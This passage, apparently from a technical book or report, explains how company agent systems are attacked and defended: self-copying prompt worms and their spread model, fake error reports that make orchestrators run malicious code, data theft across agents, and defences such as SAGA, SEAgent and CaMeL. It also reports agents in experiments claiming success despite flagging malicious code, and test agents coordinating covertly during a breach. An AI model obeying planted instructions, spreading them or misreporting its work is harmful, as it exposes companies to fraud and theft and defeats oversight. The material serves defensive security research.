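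Some of these attacks would be very damaging in the purchasing system. If the company revokes a hijacked payment agent, a compromised protocol manager can discard the request and report success, so the agent stays reachable while its owner believes it is gone. The manager can also give a hostile agent all of the analyst's one-time keys, which that agent can use in later sessions without notifying the Provider. It can skip the check that a new user is a real person, after which nobody can trace that user's agents. A compromised engine can approve contact that the analyst's policy forbids. Other attacks lock out legitimate users or copy their email addresses and passwords.

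The owner's signatures should still stop a dishonest Provider from replacing the analyst's keys with false ones, as long as the certificate authority is independent. In the original test software, Syros and colleagues ran the authority as part of the Provider, so it was not independent.

Running the Provider on several servers doesn't solve the problem by itself. SAGA can use Raft, a method by which servers keep identical records, and 2f + 1 servers can then survive the failure of f of them. Raft copes with servers that crash. A server that lies is called a Byzantine fault, and surviving f of those takes 3f + 1 servers and many more messages between them. Laws and colleagues propose four alternatives:

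| Design | How it works | Performance compared with SAGA | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAGA-BFT | Servers vote on every operation, so a few liars cannot decide the result | About 1% of the throughput on the most common requests | Very slow under heavy load |
| SAGA-MON | The cloud operator compares requests and replies with changes in the database | About 95% of the throughput | Finds an attack only after it has begun, and needs trustworthy logs |
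| SAGA-AUD | Users send test requests to which they know the right answers | About 85% of the throughput | Sees only how the Provider treats the tests |
| SAGA-HYB | Sensitive agents use voting servers, and the rest use monitored ones | About twice the average delay, with one voting group in ten | Most agents get detection without prevention |

The voting design is more usable than one would expect from its throughput. In a test with agents and servers on different continents, it added about 2.5 seconds to a task, compared with 0.3 seconds for plain SAGA, while the language models needed at least 8 seconds for even the quickest task. That delay could be acceptable for a payment agent. However, the actual overhead is probably somewhat higher, because the performance tests replicated only the database, whereas full protection requires the protocol manager and access control engine to vote as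 well.

Auditing is attractive because users can do it without the Provider's help. An auditor might register two agents whose policies forbid contact, then see whether the Provider connects them. If the Provider cheats on a fraction α of requests, and the auditor runs m checks every δ seconds that always recognise cheating when they meet it, the expected time to detection is

δ / (1 − (1 − α)ᵐ)

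With cheating on 30% of requests and four checks every 15 seconds, this is about 20 seconds. In the experiment, auditing found about as many attacks as the theory predicted, and monitoring found every attack after a short delay.

But the simulated Provider attacked all users and agents. A criminal who bribed a cloud company employee to open a route to one payment agent would leave everyone else alone, including the auditor's test agents. For the auditor, α would then be zero, and it would never detect the attack. Monitoring should do much better against such an attack because it examines every request. For a company with a few sensitive agents, using monitoring everywhere and adding voting servers for the payment agent seems sensible. Neither measure would stop a compromised Provider from copying the personal data it holds.

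### A genuine agent that misbehaves

Laws and colleagues also publish a conversation in which a malicious agent, Mallory, asks Bob's agent for the costs of a conference trip so that the two can file a joint expense report. An honest agent makes nearly the same request in another of their examples. Mallory also asks for Bob's bank account number "for reimbursement", and Bob's agent supplies it in its next message. If Bob's contact policy admits Mallory, she can pass every check in SAGA without a false identity, and even a token good for a single request would be enough to get the account number.

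Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a related attack on A2A in 2025 and named it agent session smuggling. A properly authenticated remote agent sends extra instructions during a valid session before it answers the other agent's request. In the purchasing system, the analyst might ask a supplier's agent when an order will arrive, and the supplier's agent might first ask which other invoices are awaiting payment.

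SAGA would offer less protection against session smuggling than against Mallory, because a contact policy protects the agent being contacted, and in session smuggling the victim initiates contact. The limit on requests would cap the length of the exchange, but no rule in SAGA covers what the supplier's agent may put in its replies. The analyst's owner would need a separate control on what the analyst may disclose or do in response.

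The 2026 slides list defence against prompt injection as a non-goal and describe SAGA's users as people who trust each other. That is a reasonable scope for a protocol that controls contact between agents. SAGA can verify which agent sent a message and that nobody altered it in transit, but not whether the message is true or safe to act on. It would not stop the fraudulent invoice in the purchasing example, because a genuine agent passed it to the analyst.

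## Prompt infection: how instructions spread from agent to agent

The fraudulent invoice is an example of contamination, which experiments since 2024 have shown can go well beyond one handover. Planted text can include an instruction for each agent to copy it into its output, so it spreads through a system without further help from the attacker. Later work found that the text doesn't need to be copied this way if it can mislead the agent that assigns the work.

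### Four routes through a company's agents

Instructions spread most obviously through messages, as in the fraudulent invoice example. They can also spread through shared memory, which is slower and harder to notice. If the purchasing agents share notes about suppliers, a false note from March can affect a payment in June, when nobody is likely to connect the payment with the email that led to the note.

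Many systems also search a collection of documents and add the best matches to the model's input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An attacker only has to get a document into the collection, perhaps by sending an email, and wait for a search to turn it up. Tool results are also added to the input, so when the analyst looks up a shipment on a carrier's website, the analyst's input will include whatever the site returns, even an error message.

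Hidden traits can also pass from one model to another during training, but that happens before a company deploys the model, and it requires different controls.

### The self-copying prompts of 2024

Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built an early example of prompt infection, Morris II, which spread between email assistants. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes three parts of the planted text: wording meant to override the model's other instructions, an order to repeat the text, and a harmful task such as adding private details to a reply. An assistant stored the incoming email in its RAG collection. If a later search retrieved the email, the model could repeat the planted text in an outgoing message, which the recipient's assistant would store in turn.

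The test used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company whose emails became public. In one configuration, about one generated message in five compromised a new assistant. The attack required the assistant to file, retrieve and process the email automatically, but the recipient did not have to click on anything. The test took place in a controlled setting, so it shows that such a worm is feasible, not that one has spread through public email.

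In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) applied the idea within a single application. The first agent read an email, a PDF or a web page, and the agents after it planned, summarised, edited and wrote. Only the first agent saw the poisoned document. The planted text contained different instructions for different agents and a space where they could add data as they passed it on. In the data-theft version, the document reader passed the text on, an agent with database access added personal records, and an agent that could write code sent them to the attacker. Each agent contributed a permission that the others lacked, which is the danger Chris Webber of Teleport described in groups of agents.

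Lee and Tiwari ran their tests with 120 user requests on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. When every agent could see the whole conversation, self-copying instructions were generally better than ordinary planted ones at spreading scams, malicious links and false content. They were somewhat worse at stealing data in larger groups of agents, probably because copying the text gave each agent an extra step to get wrong. When agents saw only part of the earlier conversation, the self-copying attack succeeded about 20% less often, but the ordinary instruction often failed to get past the second agent.

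Once GPT-4o had accepted the planted text, it was more dangerous than GPT-3.5 because it copied the text accurately and carried out the instructions correctly, while GPT-3.5 often garbled them. The paper also states that GPT-4o ignored 66% of self-copying attacks, but this probably means 66% of the failed attacks, since the figure comes from a breakdown of failures and the paper finds GPT-3.5 more resistant overall.

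In another experiment, 10 to 50 agents talked in random pairs in a simulated town. Each agent recalled three memories at a time, chosen by relevance, recency and importance, with a model scoring the importance. Planted text spread from one infected agent to the whole town in about 5 turns with 10 agents and about 11 turns with 50. The spread depended on a line in the text that asked for a high importance score, which raised GPT-4o's rating from 1.94 to the maximum of 10. Without that line, agents recalled other memories instead, and the infection died out after three turns. A company could avoid this weakness by scoring importance with a fixed rule, such as ranking notes from outside emails below notes from staff.

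### A model of the spread

Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, used an image instead of text. Their agents, built on the open model LLaVA-1.5, split at random into askers and answerers in each round and formed pairs. The asker sent a picture from its album, and the answerer saved it. The researchers altered a picture in ways a person would hardly notice, until an agent with it in its album would pick it for the next conversation and both agents would then produce a harmful sentence chosen by the attacker.

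When one of 256 agents was infected at the start, between 81% and 91% of the agents produced the harmful sentence in round 16, and about 98% or more did in round 24. Ordinary planted instructions, tested for comparison, infected no agents. The largest run had a million agents, and the image infected almost all of them before round 32. According to the paper's abstract, one infected agent is enough, but the team started this run with the image in 1,024 albums to save computing time.

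Gu and colleagues describe the spread with an equation like those used for infectious diseases. If p is the infected share of agents, then

dp/dt = βp(1 − p)/2 − γp

where t is the number of rounds, β is the chance that an infected asker infects a healthy answerer, and γ is the chance that an infected agent recovers in a given round. In the experiments, an agent recovered when newer pictures pushed the harmful one out of its album. A random pair has an infected asker and a healthy answerer with probability p(1 − p), and there are half as many pairs as agents, which explains the division by two. Strictly speaking, the paper's equation is for the share of agents that carry the image. This equals the share that misbehave only if every carrier does so.

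Suppose β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1. The infection stops growing when new cases equal recoveries, which happens at

p = 1 − 2γ/β = 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 75%

At that level, 7.5% of the agents catch the infection in each round and 7.5% recover. If the infection starts with one agent in a thousand, it reaches half of them in about 24 rounds. With ten times as many agents, it would take fewer than eight additional rounds.

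If γ rises to 0.4, the formula gives zero and the infection dies out. The decline is slow because 0.4 is exactly the threshold for these values. Starting from 75%, the infected share falls to about 19% after 10 rounds and is still 2.4% after 100. At γ = 0.5, it would be below one in 100,000 after 100 rounds.

The threshold follows from how many others each infected agent infects. An agent stays infected for 1/γ rounds on average, asks questions in half of them, and infects a healthy partner with probability β. Early on, while nearly all the others are healthy, it infects about β/(2γ) of them. With β = 0.8, that is four when γ = 0.1 and one when γ = 0.4. An infection can keep spreading only if this number is above one. Gu and colleagues propose β ≤ 2γ as a test for any defence, but they leave open how to build a practical defence that passes it.

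Several assumptions behind the equation fail in a company. Agents don't meet at random. In the purchasing system, every other agent deals with the orchestrator, so an infected orchestrator would expose them all at once. With only four agents, chance matters far more than averages. Recovery isn't steady, because a false note in shared memory stays until someone removes it and can reinfect agents that staff have already cleaned. On the other hand, staff can shut down many agents at once after an alarm. They can also block text they have identified, whereas the equation lets a recovered agent catch the same infection in the next round.

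The equation treats all agents as equally vulnerable, but an infection can also spread among agents that run different models. When Gu and colleagues tested a population split evenly between two models, an image designed for both infected almost all the agents.

The infected share is also a poor measure of harm in a company. If the payment agent follows a fraudster's instruction, it matters little that the other three agents are uninfected. I would use the threshold as a guide for networks of thousands of similar agents, such as personal assistants that email one another, but not as a safety target for a small team of agents with access to a bank account.

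### A false error report that redirects the orchestrator

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes an attack that works without copying instructions from agent to agent. The paper distinguishes the data that agents exchange from the metadata, meaning status reports, error messages and other information about how the work is going. An orchestrator relies on metadata to decide which agent should act next.

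In the basic version of the attack, a user asks to see a file or web page, and one agent opens it. It contains a fake error report with instructions to fix the problem by running a program. The orchestrator mistakes this for its own agent's report of an error and tells another agent to run the attacker's program. Triedman and colleagues call this a case of Hardy's confused deputy, because the attacker's request reaches the orchestrator as the output of a trusted agent.

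The researchers tested three open-source multi-agent frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, mostly with default settings. They tried three of AutoGen's several methods for choosing the next agent. They ran the main attack 60 times for each pairing of orchestrator and model, with ten trials for each combination of three error message styles and two wordings of the user's request. The malicious program would have given an outsider control of the computer, so the researchers intercepted it at the last step and counted the attempts to run it. The table gives the success rates for a malicious web page.

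| Orchestrator | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| Crew AI | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

The paper summarises these results as 45% to 64%, depending on the orchestrator. Plain averages of the rows run from about 49% to 77%, and most don't match the published averages, so the figures for individual models are safer to use.

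When a user asked directly for the same harmful action, GPT-4o never carried it out. The usual prompt-injection wording succeeded only 0% or 1% of the time. A company that tested its model only in these two ways could have wrongly concluded that its agents were safe.

Some runs show how one agent's refusal or warning can fail to stop the others. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote warnings into the code, but it reported success to the orchestrator, which then told it to run the program. In an AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file-reading agent wrote some, with a comment that nobody should execute it, and a third agent executed it. In another run, the user asked only about a harmless file, but after describing it the agents explored the rest of the folder and ran a malicious file they found there. Limiting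 their access to the requested file would have prevented this.

Running code in an isolated container protects the rest of the computer, but not the data inside the container. On Crew AI, a version of the attack designed to steal personal data succeeded in 3% to 65% of runs, depending on the models and how the attack arrived.

An ordinary access check would not have stopped the main attack, because the orchestrator was allowed to assign work and the other agent was allowed to run code. The system trusted one agent's report about its own task without checking it. A rule barring outside material from triggering code execution would have worked better, and tools such as CaMeL try to enforce such rules outside the model.

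### What newer models changed

These success rates come from 2024 models and are weak evidence of how often the same text would work on current ones. More recently, *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) surveyed 36 prompt-based attacks and found that self-copying ones covered more stages of an intrusion than any other category, though only three of the attacks were of this kind. One of them, a demonstration called AgentHopper, spread between coding assistants through code repositories. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) studied spread across different agent platforms, again in controlled environments.

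Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026), a team that includes two of SAGA's designers, report more detailed results on a recent model in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*. They study systems with no orchestrator. Each agent does the part of a task that it can, then chooses another agent and passes on the rest along with the results so far. This is called hop-by-hop delegation, and no agent sees the whole plan.

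The team had four agents work on 20 puzzles, five times each, and divided the facts needed for each puzzle among them. One randomly chosen agent was malicious. The agents ran on either GPT-6.1 Sol or the smaller open model Qwen3.8-27B. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the task reached the malicious agent in roughly 70% of runs, and the table counts only runs in which it did.

| What the malicious agent did | Measure | GPT-6.1 Sol | Qwen3.8-27B |
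| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewrote the user's task | Wrong final answers | 100% | 100% |
| Told an honest agent to give a wrong answer | Wrong final answers | 86% | 91% |
| Passed on a false intermediate result | Wrong final answers | 46% | 86% |
| Altered the record of completed work | Wrong final answers | 43% | 56% |
| Asked another agent for its relevant memories | Share leaked | 94% | 55% |
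| Asked another agent for its system prompt | Share leaked | 1% | 33% |

The wrong-answer rates cover only puzzles that the agents had solved without an attacker. With GPT-6.1 Sol, false intermediate results made about a third of the answers wrong, a figure that includes runs in which the task never reached the malicious agent.

The newer and stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was safer in only some respects. It almost never revealed its system prompt, the standing instructions from its developer, probably because OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests to reveal it. It also sometimes detected that another agent had told it to give a wrong answer. But it shared nearly all its relevant memories when another agent asked for them, more readily than the weaker model did.

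These experiments start with an agent that the attacker already controls, so they show how much damage can spread from there, but not how easily a poisoned document would take over GPT-6.1 Sol.

Laws and colleagues also propose a signed record of each task. The user signs the original request, and each agent signs its message along with a hash (a short fingerprint) of the previous message. An honest agent can then detect if someone has rewritten the task or altered the record, and refuse to continue. The signatures took negligible time compared with running the language models.

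A malicious agent can still sign a false answer, so a second component, the auditor, uses a language model to review the record afterwards and identify a culprit. Across 13 kinds of attack, the malicious agent was among those blamed 98% of the time. For four kinds, the signature checks narrowed the blame to two agents rather than one.

The auditor's task was easier than that result suggests, because it is told that exactly one agent is malicious and must name one. With four agents, guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. The paper doesn't report how often the auditor raises a false alarm when no agent is malicious, so it seems suitable for investigating a known problem but not yet for detecting one. It also runs after the task has finished, when the bank may already have sent the money.

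### Filters, labels, separate memories and fewer links

The zero-trust survey *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust* calls for rigorous validation of every message between models. It is much less clear how to validate a paragraph of English than a signature or a token. The Morris II researchers built a filter that detects self-copying text by comparing a new email with the earlier messages in its thread and looking for repetition. Such a filter could miss a false error report, which doesn't have to repeat anything, or a false claim that "the finance department has confirmed the new account", which is a normal sentence in a purchasing system.

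A filter that stops an epidemic can still let a theft succeed. In the example with β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, a filter that blocks three-quarters of transmissions lowers β to 0.2, and the infection dies out. But suppose an instruction has to pass from the intake agent to the analyst and then to the payment agent, with a 20% chance of getting through at each handover. On average, the instruction in one email out of 25 will reach the payment agent. A fraudster who sends 50 emails has an 87% chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent.

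Labels that show where a message came from are easy to add but provide little protection on their own. Lee and Tiwari put the sending agent's name in front of each message, which reduced successful attacks by only 5%. Marking agents' text with a special symbol stopped every attack at first, but 76% succeeded after the researchers altered the planted text to get around it. Combining the two methods stopped every attack the researchers tested, but they wrote those attacks by hand and acknowledge that automatically generated ones might get through.

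Another problem is that such a label identifies only the last agent to handle the text, not its original source. When the intake agent summarises a stranger's email, the summary is marked "intake agent", which gives no basis for applying David C's rule about lowering privileges.

Giving each agent a separate memory stops instructions from spreading through shared notes and makes it easier to clean up one agent without another reinfecting it, but agents can still tell one another what they remember. Laws and colleagues turned off direct access to other agents' memories before their experiments, and GPT-6.1 Sol still leaked 94% of the relevant memories when the malicious agent asked for them. Limiting how much an agent remembers helps a little. In one set of tests in *Agent Smith*, cutting the album from ten pictures to two delayed the point at which 90% of agents were misbehaving from about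 round 18 to round 23.

Cutting links between agents is the strongest of these measures where the work allows it, since text can't travel between agents with no direct or indirect connection. Some proposed defences look for agents that behave unusually and automatically cut their links, but Laws and colleagues point out that these defences rely on agents' reports about their own behaviour. Another tool, ControlValve, restricts which agents may delegate to which during a task. It needs a trusted central controller, which a company with an orchestrator could provide but a hop-by-hop system could not.

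Making agents work in a fixed order is not enough to stop these attacks. In AutoGen's Round-Robin setting, which consults agents in a set sequence, the false error reports succeeded in 60% to 100% of runs. The agent that could run code still got its turn, and it could see part of what the others had done. Companies also have to look for channels they never meant to provide. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's test agents coordinated through a shared message board during their July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

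The purchasing system can restrict what the intake agent sends to the analyst, though it can't cut the link between them. The intake agent could fill in a form with fields for the supplier, invoice number, amount and bank account, and ordinary software could reject anything else. That would leave very little room for an instruction to the analyst. A fraudster could still put a false account number in the right field, so the company would need to keep telephoning suppliers about new accounts.

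## SEAgent: stopping one agent from misusing another's permissions

A form with fixed fields limits what one agent can tell another, but for many tasks agents need to exchange ordinary sentences. SEAgent lets them do so. It records which tools and agents have passed information to one another, and it can block a tool call if the information leading to it came from a source the company doesn't trust. Ji, Wu and colleagues present it in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) as a defence against privilege escalation, including attacks in which an agent that lacks a permission gets another agent to use it.

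### Actions the request did not need

Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation by reference to the user's request, q. They write T_q for the minimal set of actions needed to fulfil it. An action τ is either a tool call or a message to another agent, together with its details, such as the account number in a payment. An agent escalates its privileges if, at any step, it takes an action for which

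τ ∉ T_q

which means that τ is not in the minimal set.

This definition is broader than the traditional one, in which a user or program gains rights it shouldn't have. The payment agent is allowed to pay suppliers, but under this definition it escalates its privileges if it pays a real invoice into a thief's account. Strictly speaking, it also does so if it sends the analyst an unnecessary message.

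The definition is hard to enforce because usually nobody knows T_q in advance. Ji and colleagues call it "oracle-defined", meaning they assume a perfect judge could list the actions. When the finance manager asks the orchestrator to settle the invoices due, she may not know which suppliers have sent one. There may also be more than one minimal set. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that can prepare a report either by processing approved records locally or by sending a broader dataset to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission it uses, even though the first would produce the report with less disclosure.

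SEAgent checks for information flows that are suspicious whatever the task, such as a stranger's text leading to a bank transfer. It does this without working out T_q.

### Five routes to a misused permission

Ji and colleagues identify five attack routes by going through every kind of input and action in their model. All five exist in the purchasing system.

| Route | Example in purchasing |
| --- | --- |
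| The user's own request | An employee who may only ask for price quotes tells the orchestrator to ignore its rules and pay someone |
| The result of a tool call | A supplier's email contains a planted instruction |
| A retrieved document | A search of the document collection turns up a poisoned contract |
| A message from another agent | The intake agent tells the payment agent to pay |
| A third-party agent's own tool calls | An installed currency agent calls a company tool it has no reason to use |

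In SEAgent's threat model, the attacker knows how the whole system works and can plant text or supply an agent with hostile instructions, but can't alter the AI models or the running software. Ji and colleagues also assume that tools are trustworthy and that agents exceed a request only when hostile text prompts them to. Both assumptions exclude real dangers, since a trusted supplier's tool can turn harmful and agents sometimes exceed a request without any attacker.

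### The search agent and the front door

One experiment combines the fourth and fifth routes on AIOS-AutoGen, a framework in which agents broadcast messages to one another. A user installs a web browser application from a third-party repository that includes a search agent. The user can't see the agent's standing instructions, which include asking the smart-lock agent to unlock the front door before every search.

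When the user next searches for something, the search agent broadcasts a request for help unlocking the door. The existing, benign smart-lock agent responds by calling its UnlockDoor tool. The search agent never had access to that tool, so a check on the search agent's permissions would have found nothing wrong. The smart-lock agent is the confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

Ji and colleagues got the same result with a benign search agent by planting the instruction in text it retrieved. They also reproduced the attacks on standard AutoGen and on AIOS-MetaGPT, where agents send messages to one recipient at a time. These demonstrations show that the attacks are possible, but they don't include success rates, so how often the attacks work is unknown.

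In a purchasing system, the installed agent might convert currencies. It has no access to the bank, but it could tell the payment agent that a conversion fee is due and give an account number. SAGA would help if the payment agent's contact policy excluded the currency agent, but not if the two agents needed to communicate for their work.

### A graph, a set of labels and four rules

SEAgent keeps a graph of each request as the agents work on it. The nodes are users, agents, tools and document databases, and an arrow from one node to another means information has passed that way. If the intake agent reads the mailbox and then writes to the analyst, the graph gains an arrow from the mailbox tool to the intake agent and another from the intake agent to the analyst.

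Each node except the user also carries fixed labels:

| Node | Labels |
| --- | --- |
| Tool | What it acts on (local, external or physical); what it does (read, write or execute); sensitivity (low, moderate or high); whether its output is trusted or unfiltered; whether its output is general or personal |
| Agent | Trusted or unfiltered |
| Document database | Trusted or unfiltered; general or personal |

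Rules refer to these labels, so a company can add a tool without writing a new rule for it. Ji and colleagues used four rules in their tests, all of which deny the call when they match:

1. Output from an external, unfiltered tool must not lead to a write or execute call of moderate or high sensitivity.
2. Highly sensitive personal data must not lead to the sending of an email.
3. Content from an unfiltered database must not lead to a call above low sensitivity.
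4. An unfiltered agent must not cause a call above low sensitivity, either directly or through another agent.

The decision engine (in NIST's terms, the policy decision point) compares the graph with the rules whenever an agent tries to call a tool. It starts with the most specific rule and stops at the first match. A rule can allow the call, deny it or require the user's approval. The user can then refuse, allow the call once or always allow that pattern. If no rule matches, the call goes ahead.

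The fourth rule looks like this in SEAgent's policy language:

```
Goal deny
Path agent:$A -> * -> tool:$B
Rule A.integrity=="UNFILTERED" AND (B.sensitivity!="LOW")
```

In the front-door attack it works as follows.

1. The search agent carries the label "unfiltered" because nobody has verified it. UnlockDoor carries the label "high sensitivity".
2. The user asks for a search, and SEAgent draws an arrow from the user to the search agent.
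3. The search agent broadcasts its request, and SEAgent draws an arrow from it to the smart-lock agent.
4. The smart-lock agent tries to call UnlockDoor. SEAgent adds the call to the graph but holds it back while the engine checks the rules.
5. The path from the search agent through the smart-lock agent to UnlockDoor fits the rule's pattern, with the search agent as A and UnlockDoor as B. A is unfiltered and B's sensitivity isn't low, so the engine denies the call and warns the user.

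The same rule would stop the currency agent from getting a fee paid. It doesn't depend on the wording of the message, so rephrasing the request wouldn't help the attacker.

The supplier's email is a harder problem because a fraudulent invoice takes the same path as an honest one, from the mailbox through the intake agent and the orchestrator to the payment agent, so the two graphs are identical. A rule that blocks this path would also block every legitimate payment that starts with an email, and an exception for legitimate payments would let the fraud through. If the manager chose "always allow this pattern" even once, she would permanently open the path to fraudulent invoices too.

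SEAgent's rules can also check the details of a call, so the company could allow payments only to account numbers already on file. This would work well, but the list would provide most of the protection, and the company could enforce it in the bank's tool without a graph.

### Memory that keeps its sources

SEAgent erases both the graph and the agents' working context after each request. If it kept the graph, a web search in the morning could make an unrelated action in the afternoon look suspicious. If it erased only the graph, a search result containing the instruction "grant location access on the next request" could stay in an agent's context with no record of where it came from.

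Some requests depend on earlier ones, so SEAgent stores past user queries, tool results and retrieved documents with their sources. A separate language model picks the entries relevant to a new request. It can only return their index numbers, so it can't rewrite them. SEAgent adds the chosen entries to the agent's context and restores the links to their sources. An attacker might influence which entries the model selects, but a planted instruction from an old email would still be linked to the mailbox it came from.

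The link can break when an agent saves information somewhere else. Suppose the company has labelled its shared supplier notes tool as low in sensitivity for writing and trusted for reading, and the intake agent copies a false bank detail from an email into the notes. No rule stops it from saving the note, and when the payment agent reads the note three months later, the graph shows only a trusted source. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are static, so the tool's label doesn't change to unfiltered when an agent saves text from an outsider there. To prevent this, the company would have to label the notes as unfiltered from the start and accept more blocked calls.

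SEAgent also keeps each user's context, graph and memory separate to address the first of the five routes. Ji and colleagues give a formal argument for this separation but don't test it. The separation depends on the system identifying the user correctly, so it wouldn't have helped against the ServiceNow impersonation.

### No successful attacks on two benchmarks

The main comparison is with IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that puts each tool in its own compartment, called a Spoke, with its own language model. A central Hub, also run by a language model, plans the task and assigns parts of it to the Spokes. If a Spoke tries to use a tool outside the plan, IsolateGPT treats the call as a possible attack.

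Ji and colleagues tested both defences on two public collections of attacks. InjecAgent plants instructions in the results of simulated tools, and the team added poisoned documents to it. AgentDojo has more realistic tasks in banking, travel, office work and Slack. The figures are the shares of attacks that succeeded.

| Test | No defence | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InjecAgent, planted tool results | 7% to 46%, by type of harm | 0% | 0% |
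| InjecAgent, poisoned documents | 50% to 80% | 43% to 55% through the Hub, 3% to 6% through a Spoke | 0% |
| AgentDojo | 39% | 0.8% | 0% |

IsolateGPT defended poorly against poisoned documents because nothing isolates the Hub from what it retrieves. The few attacks that succeeded through a Spoke did so because IsolateGPT creates temporary compartments for intermediate steps without properly checking their permissions.

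SEAgent's zeros are good results for these attacks, but they are expected from fixed rules with correct labels, because nothing a model says can override a matching rule. The tests are less informative about attacks between agents, because both collections use single agents. No large collection of confused-deputy attacks existed, so the claim that SEAgent stops them rests on the front-door case.

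It is also unclear how much useful work the rules blocked. For AgentDojo, Ji and colleagues report attack success but not how many ordinary tasks the protected agent completed. Their labels suggest that the rules could block a lot of useful work. The tool for reading received emails is labeled external, unfiltered, personal and highly sensitive, and the tool for sending email is labeled an execute tool of moderate sensitivity. The first and second rules each prevent an agent from answering an email it has just read.

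The SEAgent paper measured usefulness on a third collection, API-Bank, by counting how often the agent made the correct tool calls. False alarms are ordinary tasks that a defence mistook for attacks.

| Tools in the task | Correct, no defence | Correct, IsolateGPT | Correct, SEAgent | False alarms, IsolateGPT | False alarms, SEAgent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 70% | 54% | 75% | 5% | 0% |
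| Two | 79% | 37% | 71% | 18% | 0% |
| Three or more | 63% | 37% | 68% | 6% | 5% |

SEAgent raised only two false alarms, but API-Bank is an easy test of its rules because the first rule applies only to external sources, and many of the tools, including those that look up meetings, reminders and health data, are labeled "local". A company whose agents read a lot of outside email should expect more false alarms.

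SEAgent's memory was off in that test. In a second test with memory on, correctness on two-tool tasks fell from 74% without SEAgent to 50% with it, though it rose on the other tasks. Overall correctness fell from 73% to 68%, which the paper calls modest. The drop on two-tool tasks is large, however, and could mean that the memory model sometimes leaves out something the agent needs. SEAgent also used about a third more tokens in this test.

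The fourth collection, from AWS, involves several agents that plan trips or arrange mortgages. SEAgent met 74% of the goals in the travel tasks and 63% in the mortgage tasks, compared with 72% and 52% for the undefended system. It used 32% and 39% fewer tokens, respectively, because its memory passed on only selected parts of earlier conversations. These tests ran without labels or rules because the simulated tools lacked the details needed for labelling. The results therefore support the memory design but don't measure how often the rules would interrupt a team of agents.

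### CaMeL and the wrong guest

CaMeL, a defence from Google DeepMind, protects an agent's plan from instructions planted in the text the agent reads. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in *CaMeLoT*. One language model sees only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program. A second model, with no tools, reads untrusted text and extracts the items the plan asks for. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. A planted instruction can't reach the planning model, so it can't add a step to the plan.

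Injected text can still change a value that the plan uses. Ji and colleagues had a homeowner ask CaMeL to give his daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. CaMeL correctly planned to read the message and then grant access. But an attacker had added text to the message with a different guest ID, so CaMeL gave the attacker access.

That result needs careful interpretation because CaMeL has a second layer of protection. Nikolaou and colleagues explain that the interpreter attaches a record to each value, showing where it came from and who may read it. Before a tool runs, a policy can inspect these records and refuse the call. CaMeL's designers had pointed out that separating the two models might not stop this kind of manipulation, so they added the records. Ji and colleagues describe the two models but not the policies, so their attack probably succeeded because no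 suitable policy covered the door. Tallam and Miller (2025) write in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, a commentary from the company SentinelAI, that CaMeL by default rejects any call whose details depend on untrusted data. A system with that setting should have refused the call.

It would also have refused the homeowner's genuine request, since the daughter's real ID came from the same message. A record of where data came from can't distinguish between two IDs in one message. At best, a policy could require the homeowner to confirm the ID, preferably with the ID shown next to its registered name.

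The purchasing system has a better option because the company already holds its suppliers' bank details. One of the sample rules in *CaMeLoT* forbids a payment if untrusted data has affected the recipient or the amount. The plan could satisfy this rule by taking the account and the amount from the company's own list of orders due for payment. If it instead looks up the account using a supplier name from an email, the name affects the result, so a strict system would treat the account as untrusted too. The company would then need an explicit exception, which security researchers call endorsement, for accounts from its own supplier file.

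CaMeL has an advantage over SEAgent for payments because it tracks individual values. SEAgent's graph can show that the payment agent received information from an email, but not whether the account number came from the email or from the supplier file. CaMeL can block the payment if the number came from the email and allow it if the number came from the supplier file.

The extra precision has drawbacks. Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completes 67% of AgentDojo tasks under the strict setting, and they warn that a company with hundreds of tools would have to maintain a policy for each. CaMeL also trusts the user's request completely. *CaMeLoT* extends CaMeL to check a plan before any tool runs, for example to make sure that an approval step comes before a sensitive action. Zhou and Zhang mention multi-CaMeL, a version for several agents that sends instructions and data between them through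 separate channels.

### When no rule matches

SEAgent's engine allows a call when no rule matches, which is the opposite of what zero trust calls for. SAGA's Provider refuses contact in the same situation. Ji and colleagues wanted a system that needs little preparation and raises few false alarms, and allowing calls by default helps with both. However, it also lets through any harmful call that the rules don't cover.

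The four test rules have such gaps. If an employee saves a supplier's invoice to disk and an agent opens it with a file-reading tool, that tool counts as local under the paper's criteria, so the first rule, which covers only external tools, doesn't apply. None of the other rules covers a payment in this case, so an instruction planted in the invoice could trigger one. Ji and colleagues present their rules as a starting point, and companies can add more.

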